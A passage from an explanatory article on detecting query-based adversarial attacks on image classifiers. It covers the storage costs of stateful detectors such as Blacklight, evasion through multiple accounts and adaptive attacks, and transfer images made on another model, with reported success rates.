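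Li, Shan and colleagues prefer rejecting single queries to banning accounts, because an honest customer flagged by mistake then loses one answer instead of access to the service. Rejecting queries stops an attack only if the detector flags nearly all of the attacker's queries.

### Storage and multiple accounts

These detectors need fairly little storage. Chen, Carlini and Wagner considered a customer who constantly sends 1,800 queries a minute, the most Google allowed. Keeping 100 hours of that customer's fingerprints would take 5.5 gigabytes and cost about $0.14 a month. Blacklight's fingerprints take 1,600 bytes each, or 1.6 gigabytes per million queries. The two-phase detector used less than 30 megabytes in tests with about 30,000 queries, partly because it discards old groups.

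Searching the record of past queries can be slow. Li, Shan and colleagues needed 23 minutes to compare one ImageNet picture with a million others pixel by pixel. Blacklight instead looks up matching hashes in an index, which takes milliseconds and hardly slows down as the record grows. The operator still has to clear the record from time to time, and the detector cannot match new queries to deleted ones.

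An attacker can also divide the queries among many accounts. A detector that keeps a separate record for each account may then never collect the 50 similar queries required for detection. Blacklight and the two-phase detector avoid this by searching the queries from all accounts together, but unrelated customers can then trigger an alarm by uploading the same news photograph.

Adaptive attacks have weakened several query-sequence detectors, including Blacklight, according to both Park and colleagues and Lee and colleagues.

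### Images made on another model

If an attacker makes the adversarial image on a different model, the operator receives only the finished image, so there is no sequence of queries to detect. Chen, Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that their method cannot catch such an image, and neither can any other detector that relies on repeated queries.

The image still has to fool the operator's classifier. A finished HopSkipJump image is poorly suited to this because it lies only just across the boundary of the model it was made on. Chen, Carlini and Wagner instead tested images that the Carlini–Wagner attack had pushed far into the wrong class of another network. With each value changed by at most 0.05, the untargeted images fooled an undefended CIFAR-10 classifier 59% of the time and the targeted ones 19%.

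They suggest combining the detector with a classifier trained partly on adversarial images made on several other networks. This reduced the two success rates to 16% and 1%, but the classifier's error rate on clean images rose from 7.8% to 14.6%.
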